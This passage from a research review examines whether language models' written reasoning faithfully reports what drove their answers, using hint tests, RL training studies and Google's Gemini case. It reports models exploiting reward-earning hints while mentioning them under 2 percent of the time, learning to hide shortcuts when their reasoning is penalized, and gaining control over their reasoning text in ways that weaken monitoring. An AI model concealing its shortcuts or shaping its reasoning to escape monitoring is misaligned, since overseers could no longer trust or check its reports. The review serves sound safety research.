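Hiding the models' reasoning ranked the two models in the opposite order from the hint test. Qwen3-8B mentioned hints much more often, but hiding its reasoning changed its answers less. A gradient-based measure, which estimates how sensitive the answer is to each part of the text, gave the same ranking as the hint test. Anyone claiming that a kind of training makes models less faithful therefore has to specify the test, because two reasonable tests can give opposite results for the same pair of models.

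### What training history has to do with it

If training affects how models report their reasons, models with different training should score differently on these tests. Chua and Evans compared three reasoning models with seven ordinary ones, all of which wrote out their reasoning before answering. The table gives the percentage of switched answers whose reasoning disclosed the hint.

| Hint | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
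|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| Black square beside one option | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
| Long argument for one option | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| Answer inserted as the model's own | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model built on the same pretrained base as R1, disclosed the professor's opinion only 7 percent of the time, so the gap must come from later training. R1 learned mainly through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers regardless of how the reasoning read. Chua and Evans suggest that this training reinforces a general tendency to write down relevant considerations, because doing so helps a model get answers right.

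The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, since reasoning models also write much more and so have more chances to mention a hint. Length is probably not the whole explanation, because Yanda Chen and colleagues found that traces omitting the hint were longer on average than those disclosing it.

The last row of the table is the closest to the subject of answer-conditioned texts. Chua and Evans inserted an answer that the model wouldn't normally give, as though the model had already given it, then asked it to reconsider. A faithful explanation had to say that the inserted answer had influenced the new one. No model did this more than 10 percent of the time. Reasoning models that often disclosed a professor's opinion hardly ever disclosed that they were defending an answer already in place. (They did no better when a user replied "Are you sure?" and the model changed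 its mind.)

Yanda Chen and colleagues tracked how often a model disclosed its use of hints over the course of reinforcement learning. From an early checkpoint, the rate rose by a relative 63 percent on general-knowledge questions and 41 percent on graduate-level science questions, then leveled off at 28 and 20 percent. They also trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The models learned to use these hints more than 99 percent of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time. Rewarding only the answer therefore doesn't guarantee an honest reasoning trace, especially if the reward favors a shortcut.

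Supervised fine-tuning may pass on a habit of disclosing what influenced an answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B learned its long reasoning by imitating R1's outputs, and its 54.3 percent disclosure rate in Jia and colleagues' test is far above what Chua and Evans found for ordinary models. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two tests used different questions and judges, and neither included the model before distillation. If imitation does pass on this habit, it could presumably also pass on a habit of leaving influences out.

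### Two studies that define faithfulness differently

Two further studies from 2026 appear to conflict on how training affects faithfulness. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems, using either long explicit reasoning or only the final solutions to the same problems. They then trained the models further with reinforcement learning and used a model to judge whether each response's steps supported its answer. The models trained on explicit reasoning scored higher, especially when they had also had extra pretraining on mathematics.

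This comes close to comparing texts that record a search with texts that present its result. But the two sets also differ in size, with about a billion tokens of explicit reasoning and about 270 million tokens of solutions. And steps that support an answer may not have helped produce it.

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model that answers questions about images. They used reinforcement learning on counting and spatial questions, with most of the reward for the correct answer and a little for the right format. Accuracy rose, but the model's answers increasingly disagreed with the conclusions of its reasoning. In one example from a similarly trained model, the reasoning argued for one option, but the model chose the other, which was correct.

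Zhao and colleagues say that they measure whether the reasoning agrees with the answer, not whether it reports the model's internal process. A disagreement suggests that something besides the reasoning determined the answer, but reasoning that misreported the process would still pass if it agreed with the answer. They also warn that results varied widely between random seeds, sometimes more than between training sets.

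Giving credit only for correct answers with consistent reasoning restored agreement. But combining this reward with training on misleading captions and reasoning taught models to follow whichever supplied text happened to be helpful instead of checking it against the image.

These two studies used different kinds of model and training, and neither measured whether a model's explanation gives the cause of its answer, so they don't contradict each other.

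### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Google has reported a case in which training changed what a model disclosed. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also covered the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes. The run was small and not part of any production model.

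During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest a shortcut became 26 percent more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the solution features are a fair measure of how often the model took shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

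In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the most likely cause of the change. This comparison is the best available evidence that pressure on the wording of a reasoning trace can make what a model reports differ from what it does.

Fine-tuning on rationales also affects a model's wording, but differently from the penalty. The penalty was applied to a model that was taking shortcuts, and it discouraged the model from mentioning them. A rationale in a training set is an example of how to write about a problem, with no shortcut available and nothing to conceal. The Gemini result therefore shows that a model can learn to omit information from training signals on its text, but not that imitating answer-conditioned rationales provides such a signal.

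### Other causes of misreporting

Models could have learned to rationalize before any fine-tuning. Arcuschin and colleagues tested one model that had only been pretrained, Llama 3.1 70B, and flagged contradictions in 3.25 percent of its question pairs. They flagged 2.09 percent for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which was also trained to follow instructions. Rewards for pleasing users can't explain the pretrained model's contradictions, because it never received such rewards.

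Pretraining data contains a lot of text in which people argue for conclusions they had already reached, so it is a plausible source of the habit. But the comparison doesn't show which texts were responsible, or whether explanations were responsible at all. A model could learn from any kind of text to prefer answering "no" to certain questions, and then produce reasons for that answer.

Later training may reward convincing explanations over accurate ones. Developers often train ordinary models with a *reward model*, a program that scores whole responses according to what people are likely to prefer. It usually can't detect that a hint changed the answer, so a response that mentions the hint may look confused. Chua and Evans took pairs of responses from reasoning models, one that disclosed the hint and one that did not, and had GPT-4o score them in place of real reward models, which aren't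 public. GPT-4o favored the responses that did not disclose the hint, for every model and hint they tested. This fits the ratings described earlier, in which people found explanations written after the answer much clearer than reasoning written before it.

A third possibility is that the questions are too easy. A model that can answer immediately does not need its written steps, whatever texts it learned from. Zhao and colleagues replaced the thinking of five vision-language models with an empty passage. In 23 of 25 combinations of model and test, accuracy changed by less than 2.3 points, and in the other two it improved by 5 and 6 points.

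More questions become easy in this sense as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied two abilities that could make written reasoning less useful for checking a model: solving problems without written reasoning, and controlling what that reasoning looks like. Models that predicted text better after pretraining were also better at reasoning without writing it down, and some architecture changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could both increase models' control over their written reasoning.

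OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor in this way as they grow more intelligent, though it calls both abilities imperfect proxies. A model that can control its reasoning text doesn't necessarily use that ability to mislead. The result for model-generated data is relevant because most answer-conditioned traces now come from models, but it doesn't distinguish those traces from other model-generated data.

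According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any other current model, and nobody noticed when it came out because the benchmark for this ability didn't exist yet. Any kind of training could therefore change this ability considerably without ordinary evaluations showing it to the developer.

### Teaching a model to report what moved it

Several groups have tried the reverse and trained models on explanations chosen for their faithfulness. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, first let a model classify a text, then looked for the word that had mattered most. For a word w in text x, with ŷ as the model's own prediction, they calculated

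I(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w),

which is how much the model's confidence falls when the word is hidden. For "I hate waking up early", which the model labels negative, the word might be "hate". They then fine-tuned the model to give explanations based on this word in one of three forms. It could name the word, black it out of the text, or replace it so that the prediction would change.

The researchers tested each explanation by editing the text based on it and checking whether the model's prediction changed. The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed for a 13-billion-parameter model classifying the sentiment of short messages.

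| Form of explanation | Before training | Trained on correct labels | Trained on constructed explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0 | 14.1 | 25.5 |
| Black it out | 11.0 | 8.0 | 20.4 |
| Replace it | 30.3 | 27.0 | 59.5 |

Training on the constructed explanations raised the score in 15 of 18 cases, which covered two models, three tasks and three forms of explanation. Training on one form also improved scores on the others, which suggests that the models learned something more general than a format. Only about a third of the word-naming examples used for training passed the test themselves.

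Doi and colleagues constructed all of these explanations after the answer was known, so knowing the answer beforehand doesn't by itself make an explanation unsuitable for teaching faithfulness. The important difference from e-SNLI may be whose answer was explained. Doi and colleagues explained the model's own prediction, right or wrong, using evidence of what had affected it, whereas e-SNLI workers explained the gold label without knowing anything about the model that would later be trained on their text. If that model would have chosen the label because of a spurious cue, the worker's explanation gives it a better-sounding reason than the real one.

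Cheah and colleagues used reinforcement learning. They inserted a word or a user's opinion into a question and recorded whether this changed the model's answer and whether its explanation mentioned the insertion. The model got a reward when the two matched, so it had to mention insertions that mattered and leave out those that didn't. Their score is the correlation between influence and mention. If a and b count the influential insertions that the model did and did not mention, and c and d count the same for insertions without influence, it is

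φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)].

Suppose that 40 of 100 insertions change the answer. If the model mentions 30 of those and 10 of the other 60, then φ = (30 × 50 − 10 × 10) / 2,400, or about 0.58. Mentioning every insertion wouldn't help, because the score depends on distinguishing the insertions that change the answer from those that don't.

Training raised the score from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on a dataset the models had not trained on. The improvement carried over less well to the other kind of insertion. After training only with inserted words, one of the two models did somewhat better with users' opinions, but the other did not.

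Cheah and colleagues also fine-tuned models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models became good at this, with a correlation above 0.66, but still failed to mention the influential insertions when explaining their answers. A model can evidently have the information needed for a faithful explanation without using it. However, the fine-tuning covered only yes-or-no answers, so this result doesn't show that fine-tuning on full explanations would fail.

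*Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the texts a model imitates can affect whether it discloses what influenced its answers. The researchers fine-tuned a model on responses that acknowledge the influence of a hint, a method called verbalization fine-tuning. This raised its disclosure rate from 8 to 43 percent. They then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded following other hints to wrong answers. Disclosure rose to 94 percent, and only 6 percent of responses used a hint without disclosing it, compared with 88 percent after the same reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning.

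Jia and colleagues left the training texts and rewards unchanged and altered how the model learns from them. In one version, the answer couldn't draw directly on the prompt during training updates, so any useful information had to pass through the reasoning. They tried several such changes on arithmetic problems with a professor's guess in the prompt, and on a programming task where a model could cheat by storing the expected outputs in a table. The changes made both shortcuts more visible in the reasoning, and in some settings the models also became less likely to follow a wrong hint.

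### The missing experiment

These studies show that training can make a model report the causes of its answers more or less often. No published study appears to have fine-tuned a model on answer-conditioned human rationales and then given it a hint test, so the claim that such rationales teach models to misreport their reasons has not been tested directly. The controlled experiment with Qwen3-8B measured where the answer appeared, and the noise tests on T5 measured whether answers and rationales failed together. Neither involved a known cause that the model could mention or omit in its explanation.

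There is a reasonable argument that such training makes models misreport why they answered. A rationale written with the answer known would often fail a hint test itself, because it doesn't mention that the answer was given. In STaR, for example, the researchers removed the marked answer before training so that GPT-J's rationale would look unaided. *RAVR* explicitly instructs the model to write as if it were meeting the problem for the first time, which requires the same omission. Human annotators don't write "I was told that the label is contradiction" either. A model trained on thousands of such rationales therefore gets many examples of conclusions that were supplied in advance, but none that disclose this.

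But during this training the model's prompt contains only the question, not the hint, so nothing teaches it to adopt an outside answer without mentioning it. It is hard to predict whether the model would generalize from these examples to concealing the influence of a professor's opinion. The effect might depend on whether the rationales derive their answers or only defend them.

Testing existing models can't show whether such training makes them misreport why they answered. Developers rarely disclose how many of their training texts were written by people who already knew the answer, and nearly all models are pretrained on large amounts of human argument. A poor score on a hint test could come from either kind of text, or from questions the model could answer without reasoning.
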